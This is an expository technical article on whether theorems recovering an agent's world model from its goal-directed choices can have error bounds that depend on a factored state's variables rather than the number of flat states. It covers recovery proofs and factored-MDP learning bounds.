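# Can world-model recovery bounds count factors instead of states?

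## How an agent's choices reveal the dynamics of its world

Since 2024, researchers have proved several theorems showing that an agent competent at enough goals must have learned how its environment works, because an observer can compute the environment's dynamics from the agent's choices. The theorems treat the environment as a finite list of states with no internal structure, and that list is far too long for anything like language. Can their error bounds depend on the number of variables that make up a state instead of the number of states?

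In this literature, an agent is anything that observes the state of its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot, a game-playing program, or a language model that operates a computer. Engineers build two broad kinds of agent. Model-based agents plan using an explicit component that predicts the outcome of each action, while model-free agents map situations directly to actions. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so an agent in constant contact with it needs no internal one. Model-free systems have since learned a wide range of tasks.

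The opposite view also has a long history. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which people often cite as proof that anything able to control a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem establishes only that the best controller, under strong assumptions, acts deterministically. Even a controller that does the same thing in every state can meet that condition. Their own result is a necessity theorem in a stricter sense, because it proves that any agent at a stated level of competence must have a stated kind of knowledge, whatever its architecture or training.

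### States, goals and failure rates

Richens and colleagues describe the environment as a controlled Markov process, which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for every state s and action a, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. This is the Markov decision process used as standard in reinforcement learning, but without rewards. Each state is a complete configuration of the environment, including, for example, where the robot stands, which doors are open and how full the battery is. They treat that configuration as a single item, a flat state.

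The probabilities stay fixed over time, the agent sees the current state, and it has at least two actions. The environment must also be communicating, meaning that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. A building fails this condition if it has a shaft that a robot can fall into and never leave.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds that people use "world model" for predictive dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. Here it means only an approximation P̂ of the environment's transition probabilities. A recovery bound is a limit on the error of the P̂ that an observer can compute from the agent's choices.

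Competence means reaching goals. The simplest goal consists of a set of state-action pairs and a time at which the agent must be in that set: now, at the next step, or eventually. Any set is allowed, such as one covering a single flat state or one covering every state in which the kitchen door is open. A sequential goal is a series of sub-goals in a fixed order. A composite goal offers several sequences, and the agent needs to complete only one of them. For example, a robot that must clean the kitchen and the living room in either order, and then return to its charger, has a composite goal made of two sequences. The goal depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence, which is 3 for this robot.

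Even a perfect agent sometimes fails when outcomes depend on chance, so Richens and colleagues measure an agent against the best possible policy. A policy is a rule that turns a history and a goal into an action. An agent has failure rate δ at depth n if, for every composite goal of depth n or less, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any policy could achieve. For example, if the best policy succeeds 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 succeeds at least 48% of the time. The condition must hold for every goal up to depth n, but the theorem applies to any δ below 1, so the agent can fall far short of the best policy.

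### From choices to a probability

The proof is a procedure for questioning the agent. For example, suppose a robot faces a closed door that sticks (state s). Pushing the door (action a) opens it (state s′) with probability P = 0.3, but the observer does not know this number.

The observer gives the robot a composite goal with two branches. On one branch, the robot must first push, wherever it is, and then make N attempts at the door, of which at most k open it. On the other, it must first wait and then make N attempts, of which more than k open the door. The first action serves only to mark the robot's choice of branch. Nothing the robot does later can satisfy the other branch, so the observer needs to see only that action. Each attempt takes two sub-goals (eventually face the door and push; at the next step, find it open or find it not open) and the marker takes one, so N attempts make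 a goal of depth n = 2N + 1.

Richens and colleagues show that the robot's best chance of success on each branch does not depend on how hard it is to get back to the closed door between attempts. In a communicating environment, some policy returns to s with probability 1: it heads for s, and if a random transition takes it off course, it heads for s again from wherever it landed. To show that no other policy could do better, they add an imaginary action that takes the agent straight back to s. Adding an action can never lower the best attainable chance of success, and with this one the best chance depends on P alone. The same chance is attainable in the real environment without the extra action. The argument requires that "eventually" have no deadline, so that an agent can take even a million steps to get back to the door without reducing its chance of success.

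The number of openings in N attempts follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. For P = 0.3 and N = 20 (goals of depth 41), the best chances near the middle are as follows.

| k | Best chance on "at most k" | Best chance on "more than k" | Choice if δ = 0.2 | Choice if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.238 | 0.762 | more than k | more than k |
| 5 | 0.416 | 0.584 | more than k | either |
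| 6 | 0.608 | 0.392 | at most k | either |
| 7 | 0.772 | 0.228 | at most k | at most k |

The observer raises k from 0 and notes the first value, k*, at which the robot opens with the marker for "at most k". A robot with δ = 0.2 must always pick the better branch. At k = 5, for example, the worse branch would give it a 41.6% chance of success, less than the 46.7% that its failure rate guarantees. It switches at k* = 6, so the estimate is 6/20 = 0.30, which happens to be exact. A robot with δ = 0.5 may switch at 5, 6 or 7, giving an estimate of 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35.

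The general argument follows the same lines. Write F(k) for the chance of at most k successes. If the agent picks "at most k", its chance of success from then on cannot exceed F(k), so its failure rate guarantees that F(k) ≥ (1 − δ)(1 − F(k)), or F(k) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). Picking "more than k" gives the same inequality for 1 − F(k). At the switching point both inequalities hold together: the chance of k* or fewer successes and the chance of k* or more are each at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). For δ = 0 that figure is one half, which makes k* the median of the distribution, and the median of a binomial lies within one of its mean NP. For larger δ the switching point can drift. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which limits how much probability any distribution can place far from its mean, keeps k* within √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of NP. Dividing by N and replacing N with (n − 1)/2 gives the bound in Richens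 and colleagues' Theorem 1:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door, with n = 41 and δ = 0.2, the error bound is √(0.42/32), or about 0.115. The observer who estimated 0.30 can guarantee only that the estimate is within 0.115 of the true value, because Chebyshev's inequality applies to distributions of every shape and is loose for this one. Halving the guaranteed error takes about four times the depth. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 at the same failure rate takes 2,625 attempts, or goals of depth 5,251.

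When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster under a finer approximation, as O(δ/√n) + O(1/n), where O(1/n) means at most a constant divided by n. The 1/n term comes from the coarseness of the grid, since k* is a whole number out of N. The δ/√n term comes from the window in which an imperfect agent may switch early or late.

The bound is zero when P is 0 or 1, so the procedure recovers deterministic transitions exactly. It does worst on rare transitions. If the door opened on 1% of pushes, a perfect robot asked about 20 attempts would bet on "at most 0" openings, and the observer would put P at zero. The robot would change its bet only at 69 attempts, when at least one opening becomes likelier than none. An agent with a limited horizon can therefore be fully competent without knowing about unlikely events.

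The theorem assumes the agent is competent at every goal of depth n, but the proof uses only about n of these goals for each transition. A binary search over k reduces the number of questions further, to five for the door. The observer repeats the procedure for every combination of s, a and s′, so the total number of questions grows with the number of states.

Richens and colleagues claim only that anyone with the agent's policy could compute a world model from it. They leave open whether the agent ever uses that model. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember? (2026)* adds that in theorems of this family, an observer recovers the model by giving one task after another to a mapping from tasks to policies. An agent that has to infer its task from experience does not take tasks as input in this way.

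### Why one-step goals are not enough

At n = 1 the bound's denominator is zero, so the bound gives no information. That might be a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues settle the question with a separate result, Theorem 2. It shows that even if an agent is optimal at every goal of the form "be in this set at the next step", its choices put no limit on any transition probability.

For each target set, this agent picks the action most likely to land in it. In an environment where all actions have the same effect, every action is optimal for every one-step goal, so any pattern of choices is optimal, and the shared probability of reaching s′ can be anything from 0 to 1. An observer who sees only one-step choices can therefore never rule that environment out. The argument doesn't depend on ties between actions. Mixing a small amount of the true dynamics into this environment restores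 the true preferences between actions, but the probability of reaching s′ can still take almost any value.

From an agent's one-step choices, we can compare two actions' chances of success, but we can't determine either one. For example, if a robot pushes when its goal is to have the door open at the next step, we learn only that pushing is at least as likely as waiting to open it. The two-branch goals avoid this problem because both branches depend on the same unknown P, which the marker action doesn't affect.

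### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each state-action pair had at most 5 possible outcomes. Their agents learned from random wandering. They trained 10 agents at each of 11 training sizes, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and used goals with maximum depths from 10 to 600.

The experiments used a simpler set of questions than the proof does. The agent chose between a run of successes and a run of failures at the same transition, such as 5 successes or 20 failures in a row, and the observer looked for the lengths at which the agent's preference flipped.

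Every agent, at every depth, had a failure rate δ of 1 on some goal. This can easily happen when goals involve long runs of outcomes. Suppose the true probability of success is 0.49 and the agent estimates it at 0.51. Given a choice between 300 successes in a row and 300 failures in a row, it picks the successes, which are about 160,000 times less likely. Strictly, Theorem 1 implies nothing about such an agent, because the bound is infinite at δ = 1.

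Recovery still worked. The researchers ranked agents by n, the greatest depth at which their average failure rate stayed at or below 0.04. As n rose, the recovered model's mean error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as in the theorem.

This fall in error appears when comparing agents with increasing amounts of training. For any one agent, asking deeper questions soon stops reducing the error. With 10,000 training steps, the mean error was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 from depth 200 onward. With 500 steps, it started at 0.171 and never dropped below 0.155.

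The plateau can be explained by the agents' own sampling error. The test agents were model-based, so each one estimated the transition probabilities from its training steps and planned on those estimates. The procedure used only the agents' choices, but Richens and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that when an agent acts near-optimally by its own model, the procedure returns that model. The remaining error should then be the error in the agent's estimates. The size of the error is consistent with this. If 10,000 steps are spread evenly over 100 state-action pairs, each pair gets about 100 visits. An estimate of a probability near 0.2 from 100 visits is off by about 0.03 on average, which is where the recovered error levels out. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure still works when the theorem's premise is grossly violated, but it did not test whether a model-free learner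 has a comparable model to recover.

### What later proofs relaxed

Theorem 1 assumes an agent that never randomizes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption. The observer now looks for the k at which the agent's more likely choice switches from one branch to the other, and the failure rate must be below one half. This limit is unavoidable with two-branch goals, because an agent that tosses a fair coin for its first action always gets at least half the best possible chance of success and reveals nothing. The error still falls as 1/√n, but with larger constants. For the sticking door at depth 41 and δ = 0.2, the error bound rises from 0.115 to about 0.23.

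Cifuentes also shrinks the goals, but only for deterministic agents. In the original proof, the goal "at most 6 of 20" can be met by any of 60,460 sequences, one for each possible order of successes and failures. Cifuentes calls the number of sequences in a goal its width and shows that width 2 is enough. These width-2 goals are the ones from the experiment, which offer a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. The error is O(log n / n), which shrinks faster than the general bound's 1/√n. A perfect robot at the door prefers 5 openings in a row to 20 failures in a row, but 20 failures to 6 openings. Those two choices place P between 0.275 and 0.302.

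The saving in width can leave the agent choosing between very unlikely outcomes, which the failure rate doesn't show. On the median test, the better branch always has a chance of at least one half. By contrast, five openings in a row have a chance of 0.24%, and 100 failures in a row about 3 in 10 million billion. Because the failure rate is a ratio, the theorem still requires the agent to choose well between such outcomes, and nobody could check that by watching it try.

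In theory, an agent's choices can still reveal the dynamics of a world it only partially observes. Cifuentes shows that the bound for randomizing agents still holds when observations are noisy or incomplete, as long as the goals refer to the true, hidden states. Acting at random is then an optimal way to carry out either branch, so only the agent's first choice requires competence. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, recover a model of the observations themselves. They assume that the environment can be reset, which lets the observer repeat a question from the same history.

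The least plausible premise is that one failure rate holds for every goal. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) replaces this rate with an average, δ̄, over all transitions and all thresholds k, and also allows the agent to randomize. Nayebi estimates P by summing the agent's probability of choosing "more than k" over every k from 0 to N, subtracting one half, and dividing by N. A perfect agent chooses that branch for every k below the median and for none above, so its probabilities sum to the median.

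For an imperfect agent the proof sorts the thresholds by margin, the distance of F(k) from one half. Where the margin is wide a wrong choice is costly, so a low average failure rate leaves little room for wrong choices. Where the margin is narrow the agent may choose as it likes, but only about √N thresholds lie that close to the median. Nayebi's Theorem 1 turns this into a family of bounds, one for each cut-off between wide and narrow. With the cut-off at a margin of one quarter, the average error over all transitions is at most

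1.73/√N + 1.5 δ̄ + O(1/N)

The middle term does not shrink with depth. An agent with an average failure rate of 0.02 could leave an average error of 0.03 however long its goals are, and changing the cut-off cannot bring that term below δ̄. This is because an agent can have a low average failure rate and still do very badly on a few transitions at every depth. In the worst-case theorem, by contrast, enough depth makes up for any failure rate below 1.

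*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses uneven competence by certifying one transition at a time. It requires a failure rate below one half only on goals that test that transition, and obtains an error of O(1/n) + O(δ). The paper presents this as an improvement on the 1/√n rate of Richens and colleagues, but that rate comes from their bound for every δ. For small δ, their rate of O(δ/√n) + O(1/n) is already as fast, and their proof also uses only goals about the transition it estimates. The certifying step in *World Models in Pieces* also needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, as an input. An auditor with a simulator can therefore use it to check which parts of an agent's knowledge to trust, but an observer who has only the agent's choices cannot.

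## Where the number of states enters

The recovery bound for a single transition does not get worse as the number of states grows. The bound that Richens and colleagues prove depends only on P, n and δ, so at depth 41 and δ = 0.2 the error bound for the sticking door is 0.115 whether its building has 20 states or a million. The single-transition bounds of Cifuentes and of Lu and colleagues do not contain |S| either.

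The number of states matters when an observer wants the whole world model rather than one entry. Suppose a panel has 20 on/off switches and an agent has 5 actions. At every step each switch separately draws a new value, and its chance of being on depends on the action and the present values of three switches. Three switches have eight joint settings, so 20 × 5 × 8 = 800 probabilities describe the panel completely. The recovery theorems instead treat the panel as a flat list of 2^20 states.

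| Quantity | Formula | For the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Flat states | 2^20 | 1,048,576 |
| Rows (one per state and action) | \|S\| × \|A\| | 5.2 million |
| Transition entries | \|S\|² × \|A\| | 5.5 trillion |
| Probabilities that describe the switches | 20 × 5 × 2³ | 800 |

### The number of questions

According to Nayebi, recovering every entry takes on the order of n|A||S|² test goals. With 20 attempts per goal, the panel needs about 110 trillion test goals. Binary search cuts this to 27 trillion, which would still take more than ten months at a million per second.

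The agent's task is harder, because it must be competent at all of these goals. If it fails completely at even one of the 110 trillion, the worst-case δ is 1. As |S| grows, the same δ becomes a stronger assumption about the agent.

The theorem as stated requires even more, since it covers every goal up to depth n, not only the test goals. A single sub-goal can be defined by any set of state-action pairs, and the panel has 2^5,242,880 such sets, a number with about 1.6 million digits. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals then grows doubly exponentially with depth.

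Nayebi's average-case bound contains neither the number of test goals nor the number of states, but the number of states still determines how low the average failure rate δ̄ must be for the bound to be informative. The theorem bounds the average error over all transition entries. The entries in each row of the panel add up to 1, so the average entry is 2^−20, or just under one in a million. A model that sets every entry to zero therefore has an average error of under one in a million, even though it predicts nothing. Because Nayebi's bound never falls below δ̄, it guarantees nothing better than this all-zero model unless δ̄ is itself below one in a million.

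### The error of a whole prediction

Most useful predictions combine many entries. The chance that switch 7 will be on at the next step, for example, is the sum of 524,288 entries, one for each configuration in which it is on. Individually negligible errors can add up to a large error in that sum. The relevant measure is the row error, the sum of the absolute errors in all next-state probabilities for one state and action. No event's predicted probability can be off by more than the row error.

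A limit on the row error follows from the single-transition bound. Write P₁, P₂ and so on for the true probabilities in the row. Adding up the bounds gives

row error ≤ √( 2 / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ) × Σ √( Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) )

Impossible next states contribute nothing to the sum, which leaves the K next states that have a positive probability. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of K non-negative numbers is at most √K times the square root of the sum of their squares. The squares here are Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ), and they add up to 1 − ΣPᵢ². Since the probabilities sum to 1, ΣPᵢ² is smallest when they are all equal, where it is 1/K. The sum in the formula is therefore at most √(K(1 − 1/K)) = √(K − 1), and

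row error ≤ √( 2(K − 1) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a fixed error, the depth needed grows in proportion to K − 1. The table shows the depth that guarantees a row error of 0.1 when δ = 0.1.

| Possible next states, K | Guaranteed depth, n |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 220 |
| 5 | about 890 |
| 20 | about 4,200 |
| 1,024 | about 227,000 |
| 1,048,576 | about 233 million |

K is the number of next states possible from one state under one action, which may be far smaller than |S|. In the experiment by Richens and colleagues, limiting outcomes to 5 of the 20 states cuts the guaranteed depth almost fivefold. The observer doesn't need to know in advance which outcomes are impossible, because the procedure recovers zero probabilities exactly.

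Sparse transitions can therefore keep the row error small even in a very large environment. If each action on the panel could change only three of the 20 switches, K would be 8, and a depth of about 1,560 would be enough, even though the observer would still have 5.2 million rows to recover.

On the panel as described, every switch can change at every step. If each has some chance of landing either way, any configuration can follow any other, so K is 2^20 and the guaranteed depth is 233 million. Below a depth of about 2.3 million, the guaranteed row error is greater than the all-zero model's row error of 1.

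The 233 million is for the worst case, in which all next states are equally likely. If each switch instead lands on its more likely value 90% of the time, all 2^20 configurations are still possible, but most of the probability falls on relatively few of them. The sum of √(Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)) is then about 110 instead of 1,024, and the guaranteed depth falls to about 2.7 million.

The faster bound from Lu and colleagues does not remove the dependence on the number of states. For N attempts, their limit on the error of a single entry is

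1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

Summed over a row, the first term is |S| / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)), because it is the same for every next state, including impossible ones. The second term sums to at most δ/(1 − 2δ), whatever the number of states. At δ = 0.1, the second term alone can reach 0.125, so no depth guarantees a row error of at most 0.1. At δ = 0.05, guaranteeing that error takes about 13 million attempts, an eighth of the 110 million that the bound from Richens and colleagues requires at the same failure rate. The number of attempts is still proportional to |S|.

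### Rare transitions look impossible

Chebyshev's inequality is loose, so part of the 233 million is slack in the proof. To see how much, suppose the agent is perfect and every switch behaves like a fair coin. Each of the 2^20 next configurations then has probability 2^−20.

The observer asks about one of these configurations. As with the door that opens on 1% of pushes, a perfect agent bets on "at most 0" until at least one occurrence is more likely than none, which here takes about ln 2 × 2^20, or 727,000, attempts. The observer therefore records a probability of zero until the goals reach a depth of about 1.45 million.

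The same happens for every other configuration in the row, so the recovered row is all zeros. Each entry is wrong by less than one in a million, yet the row error is 1. Richens and colleagues call this tendency to treat small probabilities as zero a sparsity bias. It is harmless when the true row is sparse, but this row is not.

An imperfect agent can hide a rare transition for longer, because it can still bet on "at most 0" as long as the chance of no occurrences is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). With δ = 0.1, this condition holds up to about 784,000 attempts.

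The single-transition bound allows for all this, but a small absolute error can still be large relative to the probability being estimated. At depth 41 and δ = 0.2, the guaranteed error for an entry of 2^−20 is about 0.00024, which is 256 times the entry itself.

Just past N = 727,000 attempts, the perfect agent switches its bet at k* = 1, and every estimate jumps from zero to 1/N, about 1.44 times the true value. The estimates then improve steadily. The median of a binomial distribution is always within 0.69 of its mean, so a perfect agent's choices determine each entry to within 0.69/N and the whole row to within 0.69K/N. Reducing the row error to 0.1 therefore takes at most about 7.3 million attempts, or a depth of 14.5 million.

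A tighter analysis and a perfect agent together reduce the depth about sixteenfold. The depth is still proportional to K, because the observer asks about one flat state at a time and each state has a tiny probability. Questions about single switches involve much larger probabilities, and a later section derives the depth they need.

### The information in an optimal policy

The number of states also appears in a result about a much narrower kind of competence. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an agent that is optimal for one reward function, which assigns a number to each state. The agent may maximize the total reward over a fixed number of steps, a discounted total in which later rewards count for less, or the long-run average. Its policy is deterministic and memoryless, so it consists of one action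 for each state.

An observer starts out knowing nothing about the environment. Harwood and colleagues represent this with a uniform prior, under which every possible table of transition probabilities is equally likely. They prove that learning the optimal policy then gives the observer exactly |S| log₂|A| bits of information about the environment, for any reward function that does not give every state the same reward.

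The proof divides the space of possible environments according to which policy is optimal in each. With |A| actions in each of |S| states, there are |A|^|S| policies. If each is optimal in an equal share of the space, learning the optimal policy narrows the possibilities by a factor of |A|^|S|, which amounts to |S| log₂|A| bits of information. For example, with two states and two actions, there are four policies, each optimal in a quarter of the environments, so learning which one is optimal gives 2 bits.

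The shares are equal by symmetry. Suppose two policies differ only at the closed door, where one pushes and the other waits. If we take any environment where the pushing policy is optimal and swap only the effects of pushing and waiting at the closed door, the waiting policy now produces exactly the same behavior as the pushing policy did before, so it is optimal in the new environment. The swap matches environments one to one and preserves volume, so both policies are optimal in equal volumes of environments. For policies that differ in several states, the same argument works with a swap in each of those states.

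The proof must also show that ties in value between policies are negligible. The difference in value between two policies is a real analytic function of the transition probabilities, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Harwood and colleagues show that it isn't zero everywhere by constructing an environment in which the two policies have different values. Almost every action there leads to a random state, but in one state where the policies disagree, one policy's action leads directly to the highest reward.

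On the panel of switches, |S| log₂|A| is about 2.4 million bits. But 800 probabilities describe the panel, and specifying each to about one part in a thousand takes 10 bits, or 8,000 bits in total. A policy cannot contain more information about the environment than the environment's description does. Specifying the probabilities more precisely would raise the 8,000, but a policy containing 2.4 million bits about them would have to determine about 3,000 binary digits of each.

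The two figures differ because they come from different priors. The uniform prior covers a space with about 5.5 trillion dimensions. The environments that 800 numbers can describe have zero volume in that space, so an observer with this prior assigns probability zero to the world being a panel of switches.

A prior restricted to such panels lacks the symmetry that the proof uses. Harwood and colleagues show that their count holds for any prior that stays the same when someone relabels the actions separately in each state. On the panel, an action's effect on switch 7 depends on only three switches, so 2^17 = 131,072 flat states share the same effect. If we exchange two actions in one of those states, switch 7 follows a different rule there than in the other 131,071. Its next value then depends on all 20 switches, so the environment is no longer a panel of the original kind.

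Swapping the two actions in every state at once gives another panel of the same kind. But there are only 120 ways to relabel five actions identically in every state, far too few to make all 5^1,048,576 policies equally likely.

Suppose the agent gets a reward if switch 7 is on after one step. The best action depends only on the three switches that influence switch 7, so the agent needs one choice for each of their eight settings. Only 5^8 = 390,625 policies can be optimal. If the prior draws the relevant probabilities independently from the same distribution, each of these policies is equally likely to be optimal, and learning which one is gives 8 log₂ 5, or about 18.6 bits. Under the uniform prior, learning the optimal policy for the same reward gives 2.4 million bits. Rewards over more steps can make the best action depend on more switches, because the agent must then also consider what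 influences those three.

Harwood and colleagues describe their figure, |S| log₂|A|, as a lower bound on the implicit world model that optimality requires. That description is correct for an observer whose prior is uniform or has the same symmetry. They also prove that an optimal policy of this kind can reveal at most this amount under any continuous prior, and that it reveals the full amount only if all the policies are equally likely to be optimal. For an observer who already knows that the world consists of a few weakly connected variables, the figure is therefore an upper limit, and the true amount can be far smaller.

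## Factored state spaces and what they save a learner

In 1995 Craig Boutilier and colleagues introduced factored Markov decision processes, which compactly describe a world made of weakly connected variables. Learning theorists have since proved that a learner in such a world can need exponentially less experience than one would expect from the number of states. Anyone proving a recovery bound that counts factors would have to borrow from those proofs, so their exact assumptions matter.

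### The product formula

In a factored process, a state is a list of m variables, s = (s₁, …, sₘ). If each variable has v possible values, then |S| = v^m. The parents of a variable are the variables whose present values, together with the action, fix the probabilities of its next value. A variable can be its own parent, as when an open door tends to stay open. Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, write the joint transition probability as a product with one term per variable:

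P(s′ | s, a) = ∏ᵢ Pᵢ( s′ᵢ | values of i's parents in s, a )

The formula assumes that each variable's next value depends only on that variable's parents, and that the variables' next values are independent of one another given the current state and action.

With d parents, a variable has v^d settings of its parents to respond to, under each of |A| actions. Each combination needs v − 1 probabilities, because the last one follows from the rest. The whole process therefore has

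m · v^d · |A| · (v − 1)

free probabilities, which for the panel of 20 switches comes to 800. A panel of 40 switches has 1,600, although its number of flat states rises from about a million to about a trillion. Parents are expensive by comparison, since each extra parent per switch doubles the count.

Every process trivially satisfies the product formula if its whole state is treated as a single variable with |S| values. The saving comes entirely from having many variables, each with few parents.

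### Parity, marbles and shuffled labels

Suppose the panel also has a lamp that lights at the next step if an odd number of the 20 switches are on now. The product formula still holds, but the lamp has 20 parents, so its table needs 2^20 × 5, or about 5.2 million, rows. A smaller set of parents would not work even approximately. If the switches are independent and each is equally likely to be on or off, knowing 19 of them predicts the lamp no better than chance.

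The lamp's rule can be stated in one sentence, but its table is huge because the parameter count depends on how many inputs a rule has, not on how simple the rule is. Adding variables can sometimes reduce this count. The panel could compute the parity of pairs of switches, then of pairs of pairs, and so on, reaching the answer in five steps with only a few parents per variable. Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure*, use a similar device in a learning algorithm, replacing each time step with a number of steps that grows logarithmically with the number of variables.

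A conserved total breaks the other assumption. Suppose two jars share one marble, which lands in either jar with equal probability at every step. Each jar is full half the time, so the product formula assigns probability 1/4 to both jars being full and 1/4 to both being empty. Neither can happen, and the row error is 1. Adding parents doesn't help, because the two next values depend on each other, not on the present state. Kearns and Koller (1999), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, explicitly exclude such cases by assuming that no variable influences another within the same time step.

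Conservation alone does not break the product formula. If an action always moves the marble from one jar to the other, the present state and the action determine both next values, and the formula holds, as it does for every deterministic process. It fails when several variables depend on the same random event, for example when the move succeeds 80% of the time and the jars either both change or both stay the same.

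A different choice of variables can remove the problem. Suppose 30 marbles hop independently among 10 jars. The 10 jar counts depend on one another because they must sum to 30, and merging them into one variable would give it about 212 million values. But if the variables are the positions of the 30 marbles, each variable's only parent is its own previous value, and 2,700 probabilities per action describe the whole process.

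The reverse is also possible. Suppose someone shuffles the panel's 1,048,576 configurations at random, numbers them in the new order, and writes each number as 20 binary digits. Only the labels have changed, but each digit of the next label now typically depends on all 20 digits of the present one, and the next label's digits are correlated with one another. Describing the shuffle would take about 19.5 million bits, compared with the 8,000 bits that specify the panel's probabilities to three decimal places.

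The flat recovery theorems give the same bounds before and after the shuffle, but any bound that depends on m and d will change, because factoring depends on both the dynamics and the choice of variables. All the learning results below take the variables as given.

### Few parents versus few successors

Factoring is independent of sparsity, as some variants of the panel show, though the two are easy to confuse. Sparsity means that few next states can follow any one state and action.

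| Environment | Next states possible after one action | Most parents of any variable |
|---|---|---|
| Switches that all redraw at every step | 1,048,576 | 3 |
| Switches that only the agent flips | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with a parity lamp | 1 | 20 |
| A random transition table over 20-digit labels | 1,048,576 | 20 |

Relabeling the states doesn't change sparsity, which depends only on how many next states are possible. Sparsity also saves less than factoring does. It shortens the rows of the flat table without reducing their number, while factoring lets one row of a small table serve many flat states.

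### Learning without visiting every state

A learner starts without knowing the transition probabilities and must discover them by acting. In a flat environment, what happens in one state reveals nothing about any other, so the learner has to try every action in every state. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) settles the cost up to constant factors for discounted rewards, where a reward t steps away counts γ^t as much as an immediate one. With samples from every state and action, finding a policy within ε of the best takes a number of samples proportional to

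|S| |A| log(|S| |A| / p) / ( ε² (1 − γ)³ )

where p is the allowed probability of failure. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that structure in the environment can reduce the |S| and |A| in such formulas but leaves the dependence on ε and on the length of the task.

Kearns and Koller were the first to remove the dependence on |S| for factored processes. They adapted E3, which Kearns had developed with Satinder Singh for flat environments. E3 treats a state as known after enough visits and plans on a model of the known states. If a good policy exists within those states, the algorithm uses it. Otherwise, some policy has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown state soon, and the algorithm follows that policy to learn more.

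With 2^20 states, it is impractical to visit every state often enough for it to become known. Kearns and Koller instead count visits to each entry in each variable's table. Each step on the panel adds one observation to each of the 20 tables, and a configuration the learner has never seen can already be known if the entries it uses have been visited often enough in other configurations.

The algorithm also has to plan around unknown transitions while keeping the model factored. Kearns and Koller give every variable an extra value, "wandering". In the model, a variable takes this value when it makes an unknown transition, and keeps it from then on. A low reward for wandering makes the planner stay within known transitions, and a high reward makes it explore.

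The number of actions and the computing time are then polynomial in the number of table entries. The guarantee assumes that the learner knows every variable's parents and can call a planning procedure that counts as one step of computation. Under the simulation lemma, which translates table errors into errors in predicted reward, the visits needed per entry grow with the fourth power of the number of entries.

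For long-run average rewards, the guarantee also depends on the mixing time, roughly how long the starting state keeps influencing the process. Mixing can be slow even when each variable has few parents. The Ising model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to align with its neighbors, has at most four parents per variable but can take exponentially long to mix. Kearns and Koller bound the mixing time using the size of the largest group of variables that all influence one another, directly or indirectly. In two networks built for real applications, with ten and eight state variables, the largest groups had only three or four variables.

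### Why errors add instead of multiplying

A model of a factored process multiplies m estimated probabilities together, which might seem to make small errors explode. Osband and Van Roy prove that they only add up:

row error of the joint prediction ≤ sum of the row errors of the m factors

The proof starts with two factors. For any probabilities p, q and their estimates p̂, q̂,

|pq − p̂q̂| ≤ q|p − p̂| + p̂|q − q̂|

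In the sum over all pairs of values, the weights q and p̂ each add up to 1, which leaves the row error of the first factor plus that of the second. Repeating the argument adds the other factors one at a time.

They combine this with a bound on each factor's error. After t samples of a row with v possible values, the row's error is at least x with probability at most 2^v · e^(−tx²/2).

Suppose a learner wants a row error of at most 0.1 for every prediction on the panel, with 95% confidence. A row error of at most 0.005 for each of the 20 switches is enough. By the inequality, this takes about 885,000 samples for each of the 800 table rows, or 708 million in total if every sample counts toward only one row, though in practice one step supplies a sample for all 20 switches. For the flat table, the same inequality requires 145 million samples for each of 5.2 million rows, or about 760 trillion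 in total, which is about a million times as many.

### Regret with known parents

Later work mostly measures learners by regret, the total reward a learner loses over T steps by not following the best policy from the start. Osband and Van Roy proved near-optimal regret bounds for two algorithms. One draws a model at random, with probability proportional to its plausibility given past experience, and follows that model's best policy until the episode ends. The other, an optimistic algorithm, plans with the most favorable model the data allow, so it keeps trying actions that might turn out well until it has evidence that they don't.

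Their example is a production line where each machine is affected only by itself and its direct neighbors. Lengthening the line adds machines to learn about, but each machine still has at most three parents.

J = v^d · |A| is the number of rows in one variable's table, and H is the number of steps in an episode. The regret bounds below omit constants, logarithms and the regret from learning the rewards.

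| Result | Growth of regret |
|---|---|
| Best possible in a flat environment | √( H \|S\| \|A\| T ) |
| Osband and Van Roy | m H √( v J T ) |
| Tian and colleagues | m √( H J T ) |
| Chen and colleagues | √( m H J T ) |

The last two improvements came in 2020. *Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Tian, Qian and Sra, 2020) removed the factor √v and one factor of √H. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) then removed a factor of √m by analysing more finely how much each variable contributes to the variance of future rewards.

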